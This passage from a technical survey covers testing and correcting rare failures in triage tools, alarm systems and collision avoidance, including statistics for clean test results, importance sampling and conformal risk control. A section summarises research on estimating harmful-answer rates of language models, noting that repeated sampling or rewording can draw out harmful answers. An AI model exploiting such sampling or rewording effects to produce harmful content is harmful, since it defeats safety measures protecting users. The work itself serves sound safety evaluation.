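An operator can now find 60 of the 100 emergencies by answering only 160 alarms, a large improvement. But the 30 emergencies with an amber alarm are harder to find than before, because only one amber alarm in 164 is true. The plant has gained a lot if those 30 are mild or slow to develop, but if they include a kind of severe emergency that the detector scores too low, operators have a reason to ignore it because its alarms are amber. An evaluator should therefore check which emergencies are in the amber group, as well as how many.

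### Machine learning for floods and failures

Software can help operators during an alarm flood by recognising its cause. *Pattern matching of alarm flood sequences by a modified Smith–Waterman algorithm* (Cheng, Izadi and Chen, 2013) adapts a method that biologists use to compare DNA. The method lines up two sequences of alarms and scores how well they match, allowing for gaps and for small differences in order between alarms that sounded at nearly the same time. If the current flood resembles one that followed a pump failure last year, the operator can check the pump first.

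This approach works only if the records contain a similar alarm flood. It should work best on upsets that a plant has had several times, which its operators usually already know how to handle. A flood like the one at Milford Haven may have no close match. In that case, the software would do better to report no match than to name the nearest past cause, because a wrong diagnosis could use up the few minutes available.

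Other models try to prevent the emergency by predicting when equipment will fail. The best-known test data come from NASA, which simulated aircraft engines that gradually wear out. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) describe the data in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*. A model estimates how many flights each engine has left. If it says 40 and the engine fails after 30, the prediction is ten flights late. The usual score penalises lateness more than earliness. For an error of d flights, the penalty is

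exp(d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early,

exp(d/10) − 1 if it is late.

| Size of error | Penalty if early | Penalty if late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flights | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 30 flights | 9.1 | 19.1 |
| 50 flights | 45.8 | 147.4 |

The penalties grow so fast that a prediction 50 flights late for one engine counts as much as predictions 10 flights late for 86 engines. Good average performance can't hide such an error, although it could with a score based on accuracy.

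But the score measures the size of an error, not the danger it causes. If an engine has 100 flights left and the model predicts 150, the penalty is 147.4, although there is plenty of time to correct the estimate. If an engine has 5 flights left and the model predicts 15, the penalty is only 1.7, even though the engine may fail in service. For small errors, the penalty for overestimating an engine's remaining life is only about 1.3 times the penalty for underestimating it. An airline that thinks an engine failure is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary overhaul would need a much steeper penalty near the end of an engine's life.

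Tests on real upsets are harder to arrange, so much of the research on fault detection and alarm floods uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Researchers can trigger a known fault in it as often as they like, which gives them plenty of reliably labelled examples. But the simulation includes only faults that its designers anticipated, and it leaves out problems such as a padlock that was never fitted or a supervisor who has got used to freeing a stuck gauge. A high score on the simulation shows that a method can recognise those faults, but gives little indication of how many alarms it would raise in an ordinary month at a real plant, or whether the operators would still be answering them.

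## Testing for rare failures

A tool that under-triages one emergency in 200 has a 78% chance of making no such mistake in a test of 50 emergencies. Testing on more emergencies helps, but they are scarce. Testers can also construct test cases, search for failures in simulation, or extrapolate from the worst results they have. Some of these methods estimate how often a tool fails, and others only show that it can fail.

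### What a clean result proves

If a tool fails on a proportion p of cases, its chance of passing n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n.

If a tool misses none of the *n* emergencies in a test, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. To show with the same confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a tester needs 299 emergencies without a miss, or 473 with one miss. If 1% of users have an emergency, the tester would have to follow about 30,000 users to find 299 emergencies.

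The cases also have to be independent. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers about four textbook emergencies. If the answers were independent, the upper bound would be 2.3%. But there were 32 answers about each patient, and if each patient counts only once, the bound is 53%. (The rule of three would give 75%, because it is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

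The right figure depends on how similar the answers about one patient are. With m answers per scenario and a within-scenario correlation r, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1) × r.

The equivalent number of independent cases is the number of answers divided by the design effect. The correlation is 0 if answers about the same patient are no more alike than answers about different patients, and 1 if answers about the same patient are always identical.

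| Correlation r | Design effect | Independent cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 128 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 31 | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 7.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 32 | 4 | 53% |

The 128 answers can't show which row applies, because they were all correct. In the other two emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 times for the asthma patient and 5 of 32 times for the DKA patient, which gives a correlation of about 0.67. Two patients are far too few for a good estimate, but at that value the bound would be 40%. More repetition would hardly lower it, because four scenarios with this correlation can never provide more information than about six independent cases.

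Even the 53% applies only to textbook emergencies like these four.

### Test sets with extra emergencies

The simplest way to get enough emergencies is to put more of them in the test than a real service would see. The tester then measures the failure rate in each group of cases and weights it by how common the group really is:

overall rate = sum over groups of (real share of group) × (failure rate in group).

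*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested a tool on 770 cases, of which 406 were urgent. The tool under-triaged 28 of the urgent cases (6.9%, 95% confidence interval 4.6% to 9.8%). The researchers had decided in advance that the upper end of the interval had to be below 5%, so the tool failed. To pass, it could have under-triaged at most 11 urgent cases. If only 5% of the 770 cases (about 38) had been urgent, the upper end of the interval would have been above the limit even if the tool had under-triaged none of them.

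The positive predictive value must be adjusted for how common urgent cases are in ordinary use. In the test, 378 of the tool's 395 recommendations to seek immediate care (96%) went to urgent cases. If only 5% of real users had an urgent problem, then at the same error rates only about half of these recommendations would go to urgent cases.

Reweighting assumes that the test cases in each group resemble the real ones, so it can correct for having too many emergencies but not for having the wrong kind. ChatGPT Health under-triaged "evolving" emergencies in 51.6% of its answers and textbook ones in none. Its overall under-triage rate for emergencies would be about 5% if one real emergency in ten were evolving and 26% if half were, but nobody has measured that share.

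The choice of test cases can greatly change the measured failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA results for one version of ACAS Xa, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The system had near-collisions in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters in one simulated set and 187 of every 10,000 in another. Its advantage over TCAS was 20% in the first set and 54% in the second. Neither failure rate means much without a description of how the encounters were constructed.

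Because of the forecaster's dilemma, a tester who adds cases for having turned out badly should also report false alarms from the same test.

### Changing one detail at a time

To find out what causes a failure, a tester can change one detail of a case and nothing else. Each case is then compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between cases don't affect the result. Only the cases whose urgency rating changes help show whether the detail tends to raise or lower urgency. Suppose that adding a reassuring remark to 100 cases lowers the rating in 8, raises it in 2 and leaves 90 unchanged. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the remark tends to lower urgency.

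Changing only one thing in a written case is difficult. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes rewritten as patients' messages, the physician who checked them found that eight had changed in content or urgency. Of these, four had weaker signs of urgency, and one had a relative telling the story. The team replaced all eight. If the team had kept them, milder symptoms could have caused some of the apparent effect of the new style.

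This method estimates how a detail changes the tool's answers on the test cases, not how often the tool fails in practice. For the DKA patient with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 4 of 8 answers when the patient was Black and 1 of 8 when the patient was White. If race had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 28% of the time. Even if the difference were real, it might not hold for any other patient.

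Changing details one at a time also misses failures that occur only when two details change together. The Mount Sinai researchers avoided this by testing every combination of four details with two values each, which requires 16 versions of a vignette. Testing ten such details this way would require 1,024 versions.

### Importance sampling

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful cases. *Importance sampling* simulates dangerous cases more often, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling.

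Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails only when a pilot reacts unusually slowly. Pilots react this slowly in one encounter in 1,000, and 20% of those encounters end in a near-collision. The failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 encounters would have an 82% chance of showing no failures.

The tester instead makes half of the simulated pilots slow, then weights each encounter by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

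| Pilot's reaction | Real share | Share in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Normal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

In 1,000 simulations, about 500 pilots are slow and about 100 of them have a near-collision. The raw failure rate is 10%. The weighted estimate is

100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002,

which is correct. Its typical error is about 10%, and ordinary simulation would need roughly 550,000 encounters to do as well.

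The method works only if the test can produce every kind of failure that can really occur. Suppose that one in 10,000 encounters with a normal pilot also ends in a near-collision, so that the true rate is 3 in 10,000. If the tester simulates only slow pilots, the estimate will stay at 2 in 10,000 however many simulations are run. If half of the simulated pilots are normal, the estimate will be right on average, but about 95% of tests with 1,000 encounters will contain no failure by a normal pilot and will underestimate the rate. A single failure by a normal pilot would raise the estimate from 2 to 22 in 10,000 because of its large weight. The method also needs the correct real-world shares of slow and normal pilots. If pilots are slow in one encounter in 200, rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the estimated risk from slow pilots will be a fifth of the true value.

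Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to chatbots, which can answer the same message differently each time. They want the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular message. They first compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and add the difference to its activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then sample answers from this altered model, let another model judge which are harmful, and weight each harmful answer by

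(probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

The estimate is the average over all sampled answers, with harmless ones counting as zero. To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers can let the altered model write only the beginning of an answer, or mix its word probabilities with the original model's. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

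The same study shows that testing one answer per message can miss harmful answers that appear with repeated sampling. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

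This method could estimate how often a triage chatbot under-triages a particular patient, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of ChatGPT Health don't have. The judge can also make mistakes, and when failures are very rare, a few false positives can outnumber the real failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable way in which a system could fail. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X before the system was finished. Their simulator included the aircraft, the collision-avoidance software and the pilots, whose turns and climbs followed a statistical model based on radar data. The search works in four steps:

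1. A learning algorithm chooses what the pilots do at each second of an encounter, while the software under test responds as usual.
2. At the end, the algorithm gets a reward for a near-collision. If there was none, it gets a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
3. At every step before that, it also gets the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' behaviour, so an unlikely manoeuvre costs more than a common one.
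4. The algorithm repeats the encounter thousands of times, returning more often to choices that scored well.

The distance penalty lets the algorithm learn from near-failures, whereas random sampling treats a miss by 600 feet the same as a miss by six miles. The probability term matters because almost any system fails if the surroundings are hostile enough. A pilot who suddenly dives at a passing aircraft can defeat any alert, but hardly any pilot would.

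The researchers found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched, and in 25 of the 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time found none. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages from one another and got the same instruction, which kept them at the same height. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

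A variant of the method looks for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. Across 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS would have avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X would have avoided. The 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so here too the number of distinct situations is more informative than the raw count.

The search can find only failures that the simulator allows. In this simulator, the sensors made no errors, so the search could not have found an accident that begins with a faulty reading, as the 737 MAX crashes did. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars, and its conclusions also call for more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

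### Why a search gives no failure rate

The search found near-collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters, but a later version of ACAS Xa had them in only about 0.017% of randomly simulated ones. The first figure is about a thousand times higher because it counts every starting situation from which the search algorithm, with 2,000 attempts at each, found at least one route to a near-collision. The researchers had also chosen starting positions that were likely to lead to one.

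A search for failures doesn't measure how often a system fails. Suppose one system has a single kind of failure, which occurs in 1% of cases, and another has 1,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in a billion cases. A good search will find failures in both, and many more kinds in the second, but the first system fails 10,000 times as often. To get a rate, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes to failure, and the search looks only for the most probable one. An unsuccessful search doesn't give a rate either. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it may mean that no failure is possible from that starting point or that the algorithm didn't find one.

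Some testers rewrite their messages to a chatbot until it fails. If it fails after 500 attempts, they have shown that the failure exists, but the wording that caused it may be one that no patient would ever use. They may also miss a common failure because they varied the wrong part of the message.

Finding a failure often justifies fixing it. To estimate how often it happens, a tester can use what the search found to decide what to sample. If aircraft tend to collide when they cross in altitude during a pilot's delay, the tester can use importance sampling to simulate more of these crossings, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The tester can also check flight records to see how often such crossings occur.

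### Extrapolating from the highest risks

A tool that passes every test case may still fail when millions of people use it. *Extreme value theory* uses the pattern among the highest observed values to estimate the risk of even higher ones. It doesn't work on urgency levels, but it does work on the probability that a chatbot under-triages a message. That probability can vary between 0 and 1 even if every answer in the test was correct.

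Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this approach to predict harmful answers. For each test message, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer and convert it to a score,

score = −log(−log p).

Researchers rank the messages by score, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of messages that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that one message in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed. They then convert that score back to a probability.

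In an invented example with 1,000 messages, one in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. On the straight line, −log p falls by the same proportion each time the number of messages increases tenfold. Here it falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, so the next values are 3.1 for one in 10,000 messages and 2.0 for one in 100,000.

| Share of messages | Probability of a harmful answer is at least | Source |
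|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Extrapolated |

Small risks can also add up, even when no single message is likely to cause harm. If 100,000 people each send a message with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets a harmful answer is 63%.

The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, mainly tested Claude models with requests for information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 messages. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they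 make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, although all the probabilities were small. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than that of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

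The forecast assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve and that future messages will come from the same source as the test messages. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change. If older patients start using a triage chatbot that was tested on young adults, the risks could be quite different, and extrapolating further wouldn't reveal them.

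Extrapolation is also not useful when a test has already found a severe failure. In the ChatGPT Health test, the highest failure probability, for the asthma patient, was already close to 90%. Finding out how many real patients resemble this one would still require data on patients.

### Reporting a test of extreme cases

A report on a tool's performance on rare cases should give, for each urgency level, the number of distinct scenarios, the direction and size of the errors, an uncertainty interval that accounts for clustering, and the agreement among the people who set the labels. The table gives an example for ChatGPT Health's emergencies, including the textbook cases.

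| What to report | Result for level D |
|---|---|
| Distinct scenarios | 6 patients, 192 answers |
| Direction and size of errors | 33 answers one level too low, all about 2 patients |
| Under-triage rate, with 95% interval clustered by scenario | 17% (roughly 0% to 54%) |
| Agreement on labels | High among three physicians; a physician in a later study disputed the asthma label |

Treating the 192 answers as independent would give an interval of about 12.5% to 23%. The wider interval treats each patient's under-triage rate as a single observation. It is crude with only six patients, but it correctly shows that the test can't distinguish a very safe tool from one that misses half of all emergencies. With more scenarios, an evaluator can repeatedly resample whole scenarios with replacement, recalculate the rate each time, and take the interval from the spread of the results. This doesn't work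 if the tool made no errors, because every resample will also show none. The evaluator should then use the exact formula for a test with no errors, with n as the number of scenarios.

A test should record whether a tool ranks a case too high or too low. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* numbers the urgency levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's, so a positive number means over-triage. Opposite errors cancel in an average, so a tool that ranks ten mild cases one level too high and ten emergencies one level too low has an average error of zero. Reporting the average error separately for each level avoids this.

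A single measure of agreement can also hide missed emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Grok 4.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but it severely under-triaged the case in 5 of 50 high-risk answers. The study reports these errors separately and also counts answers that gave no clear recommendation.

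If the labels allow two urgency levels for a case, the report should state how often the tool chose the lower one. When physicians accepted either C or D, ChatGPT Health chose C, the less urgent level, 72.7% of the time.

Testers also have to report how often the labelers agreed at each urgency level. If two physicians each call 5 of the same 100 cases emergencies but never pick the same ones, they agree on 90% of all cases but on none that either called an emergency.

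Labelling errors limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If a tool misses 1% of true emergencies, but 4% of the cases labelled as emergencies are actually less urgent and the tool ranks those correctly, the measured under-triage rate will be about 5%. Adding more cases will make this estimate more precise but won't correct the error. To measure a rate of 1%, an evaluator should have several physicians label each case independently, then report results for both the full set and the cases on which all the physicians agreed.

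## Ways to correct errors at the extremes

The right remedy for a missed emergency depends on why the tool missed it, and every remedy costs something, usually false alarms.

| Fault | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order right, probabilities wrong | Recalibration | More alarms wherever the corrected probability passes the threshold |
| Probabilities wrong mainly for extreme cases | Training that penalises errors in the tail | Worse forecasts of ordinary cases |
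| Threshold too high | Conformal risk control | However many false alarms the promised miss rate requires |
| Model overlooks a known danger sign | Override rule | An alarm whenever the sign appears, even if harmless |
| Too little information, or contradictory information | Deferral | Work for staff and delay for patients |

Stating in a chatbot's prompt how serious each kind of error is, or relabelling its urgency levels, also moves the threshold. A maximum waiting time limits the delay for a patient the tool ranked too low, but doesn't correct the ranking.

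### Recalibration

Recalibration adds a function that converts a model's scores into better probabilities, without changing the model itself. Developers fit the function on cases that weren't used to train the model. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) recommends checking the result on a third set of cases.

*Logistic scaling*, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) gives the formula for a score f:

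probability = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B)).

The fit finds the A and B that make the observed outcomes most likely. Estimating two numbers doesn't take much data, but the fit is only accurate if the true relation has roughly this shape.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability of an emergency never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score, and wherever a group has a lower emergency rate than the group ranked below it, the method merges the two and assigns their average rate to both. The estimated probability therefore rises in steps.

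In the earlier example of 10,000 callers, isotonic regression would raise the top group's forecast from 0.50 to the correct 0.90. Logistic scaling of the log odds would apply the straight line fitted in that example. This would leave the top group's forecast too low and raise the forecast for the 900 callers in the middle group to 0.14. A service with a threshold of 0.12 would then refer all 900, and 810 of those referrals would be false alarms.

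Neither isotonic regression nor a rising logistic curve can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a tool scores 100 asthma patients at 0.2 and 100 patients with colds at 0.4, but 30% of the asthma patients have an emergency and only 10% of the patients with colds do. Isotonic regression merges the groups and assigns everyone a 20% risk. A rising logistic curve still ranks the patients with colds higher. To rank the asthma patients first, the tool needs information beyond the score that separates the two groups.

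Both methods are also unreliable at the top of the scale, where there are few cases. If the three highest-scoring patients in the calibration set all have emergencies, isotonic regression will give a 100% risk to every later patient who scores as high. If the true risk is 70%, all three will have emergencies about a third of the time. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) describes this overfitting and suggests merging the top two steps of the fitted step function. This makes the estimate more stable, but gives the most severe cases the same estimate as the next most severe.

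Logistic scaling doesn't jump like this, because ordinary cases largely determine the curve, but for the same reason it can be badly wrong at the top. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found that logistic scaling outperformed isotonic regression with fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases. But 2,000 callers like those in the example would include only 20 from the top group, so even a set of that size provides little evidence about the tail. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) cites an earlier finding that a few outlying scores can strongly distort both methods.

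Developers sometimes cause miscalibration by discarding most non-emergencies to balance the training data. If they keep one in ten, the model's odds of an emergency will be ten times too high, so a predicted 50% should be about 9%. Dividing the odds by ten corrects this. Standard logistic scaling usually helps, but *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that it can't fully correct the error, even for an otherwise perfect model.

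### Training for the tail

Developers can instead change what the model learns to minimise. Wessel and colleagues did this for British wind speeds by adding a penalty:

loss = average forecast error + γ × tail miscalibration.

The second term combines the two checks for tail calibration. It takes the severity values z from days above the threshold, multiplies them by the occurrence ratio, sorts them and measures their average distance from an even spread between 0 and 1. γ sets the weight of this term relative to ordinary accuracy. As an alternative, the researchers added a threshold-weighted score, which rewards forecasts of extremes for accuracy as well as calibration.

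They treated winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme, and tested each model on later data from the same 124 stations. The table shows how results with γ = 5 changed compared with ordinary training. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added to the loss | Overall accuracy | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
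| Simple formula | Weighted score | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network, fixed curve shape | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network, fixed curve shape | Weighted score | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The 187% looks worse than it is, because the simple formula was already well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, it gained more in the tail than it lost elsewhere. Even so, the weighted score seems the better choice here, because it gave most of the benefit in every model with almost no loss of accuracy. The tail penalty also made forecasts of extreme winds slightly less accurate in all three models, even where it made them much better calibrated.

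The researchers also trained each type of network 100 times from different random starting points. Networks of the same type had nearly the same overall accuracy but very different tail calibration. A developer who trains one network and checks only its average score may therefore get good or bad tail calibration by luck. A simple precaution would be to train several networks and compare their tail calibration, if there are enough extreme cases to do this.

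Wessel and colleagues don't report false alarms, but a triage study shows that a similar change to training can have drawbacks. For *CRS-Triage*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency-department records from a data set of 418,100 visits, penalizing under-triage more heavily than over-triage.

| Penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
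|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 prevents 34 cases of under-triage per 1,000 patients and adds 25 of over-triage. Raising it from 3 to 5 prevents another 16 cases of under-triage but adds 34 more of over-triage. These rates combine all five urgency levels, so they don't show how many of the patients who benefit are critically ill.

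### A threshold with a promised miss rate

*Conformal risk control* uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a set level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, take the least cautious setting that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on n labelled cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted average loss and B is the largest loss that one case can cause. For triage, the labelled cases are emergencies, and a miss counts as 1, so B is 1. If the tool misses k of the n emergencies at a given threshold, the condition becomes

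(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the tool missing the next emergency. Even if the tool misses none of the n emergencies, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so a 5% guarantee needs at least 19 emergencies and a 1% guarantee at least 99.

| Misses among the labelled emergencies | Emergencies needed for 5% | Emergencies needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 99 |
| 1 | 39 | 199 |
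| 5 | 119 | 599 |

With 19 emergencies, the method sets the threshold at the lowest score among them. If the next emergency comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking by score, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking lowest and falling below the threshold. With 18 emergencies, no threshold can meet the condition, so the method uses its most cautious setting and flags everyone.

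A test needs 59 emergencies without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Conformal risk control needs only 19 because its guarantee covers only the average miss rate. If many hospitals each set a threshold from their own 19 emergencies, their miss rates would average 5%, but about 38% of the hospitals would have a miss rate above 5%, and 14% would have one above 10%. No hospital could tell from its 19 cases whether its own miss rate was above either level.

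The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate across all kinds of emergency. Suppose one emergency in 20 is an asthma attack without the textbook signs, and the tool misses all of those and nothing else. Its miss rate is 5%, which still meets the guarantee. A hospital can set a separate threshold for each kind of emergency, but then it needs 19 labelled cases of each.

If these asthma attacks rise to one emergency in five, for example during a bad pollen season, the miss rate becomes 20%. The 5% guarantee no longer holds because the new emergencies don't come from the same population as the labelled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper limit on the miss rate when this happens, but it grows with every labelled case that differs from the new one. With 99 labelled cases, a difference of one percentage point in each could raise the limit from 5% to as much as 104%, so it is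 useless here. If a hospital knows how its case mix has changed, it can give more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. This works only if patients with the same symptoms still have the same chance of an emergency.

The method doesn't correct the ranking, and it puts no limit on false alarms. Suppose a tool ranks 19 of 20 emergencies above every other patient and the twentieth below all of them. With 20 emergencies, a 5% guarantee allows no misses, so the threshold has to drop to the twentieth patient's score and the tool flags everybody. With 39 emergencies and still only one ranked that low, the method would allow that miss, and the false alarms could disappear.

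The method also requires that lowering the threshold never increase the loss. This holds for the tool's own misses but may not for the tool and its operators together, since people who get many false alarms stop answering true ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail by almost any amount when this requirement isn't met. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses if the choice of threshold is stable, which roughly means that adding one case doesn't change the result much.

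### Rules that override the model

An *override rule* raises the urgency of a case whenever a particular danger sign is present, whatever score the model gives. It can correct errors that more data won't. For example, the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, so a hospital could add a rule against sending any patient with asthma home on the basis of the model's score.

Many hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to spot patients who are getting worse. Nurses award points for seven observations, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, with up to 3 points for an extreme value. The Royal College of Physicians in London recommended calling a doctor if the total reaches 5, or if any single observation scores 3, even if the total is lower.

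In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues used 942,887 sets of observations from hospital patients in Portsmouth to work out what the second part adds. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care within 24 hours.

| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor per day | 220 | 307 |
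| Serious outcomes detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of serious outcomes detected | 93.6% | 96.3% |

The override adds 87 calls a day, or roughly 1,000 for each additional outcome detected. Jarvis and colleagues consider this out of proportion to a 3% gain in detection. But the share of outcomes missed falls from 6.4% to 3.7%, a large reduction for patients who would be missed using the total alone. By the cost formula, the rule is worthwhile only if missing a serious outcome is about 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary call. That may be true of a preventable death, though detecting a patient's decline doesn't always prevent the death.

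A score of 3 on a single observation was also a weaker sign of danger than the rule implies. For patients whose total of 3 came from one observation, the odds of a serious outcome were about a quarter of those for patients with a total of 5. Among single observations, only a temperature of 35°C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that an override might use more extreme limits than those that now score 3.

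These results may understate the danger of an extreme sign. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one glaring abnormality is easy to notice and treat. If treatment saved some of those patients, their risk looks lower in the data, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma. The study also comes from a single hospital trust, and several of its researchers had financial ties to the company whose software recorded the observations.

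Other evidence is mixed. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared a later version of the score with a system based on single signs in 1,586 emergency patients. Nurses had put each patient in one of the two most urgent levels. The single-sign system had the strongest association with death and with critical care in the emergency department, but its AUROC was below 0.7 for every outcome. A review published by HQSC, New Zealand's health quality agency, concluded that total scores appear to work better than lists of single criteria, but it found little evidence on the net benefit of either.

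Any fixed limit is partly arbitrary. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports a study in which deaths rose gradually as blood pressure and oxygen levels fell, with no natural cut-off. A patient just inside the limit is therefore in almost as much danger as one just outside it.

An override also works only if someone measures the sign that triggers it. A low-oxygen rule could have sent ChatGPT Health's asthma patient to the emergency room in the version of the case that included test results, but not in the version with symptoms alone. The measurement should come from a separate source if possible, because at Buncefield one stuck gauge disabled three alarms. Such a rule is safest if it can only raise urgency, unlike the one on Air France 447 that silenced the stall warning below 60 knots.

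### Handing the case to a person

When information is missing or contradictory, the tool can defer the case. Qiang and colleagues built a model that gives each patient a confidence score, based partly on how many vital signs are available and whether they agree with the written complaint. When the model deferred the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence, under-triage among the rest fell from 9.6% to 4.7%.

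Some of that improvement comes from passing difficult patients to someone else. Out of 1,000 patients, the model would under-triage 96 if it ranked everyone. After deferring 200, it under-triages about 38 of the other 800. The remaining 58 or so are among the deferred patients and make up 29% of that group. The study doesn't measure how often staff would under-triage the deferred patients. If they did so as often as the model, total under-triage would stay the same. The study also scores the model against the triage levels in the hospital's records, so if a nurse ranked a patient too low and the model repeats the error, the model's answer counts as correct.

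Deferral protects the most severe cases only if the tool is unsure about the ones it gets wrong. ChatGPT Health was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and OpenEvidence deferred only for patients at less urgent levels. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even very accurate models often answer medical questions when they should abstain. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

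The first results from letting models ask for more information, instead of only abstaining, are disappointing. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested models on 50 synthetic cases, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each. A model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. For Qwen, an open model, the paper compared these three options with a simpler choice between deciding and abstaining.

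| Qwen, 200 situations | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

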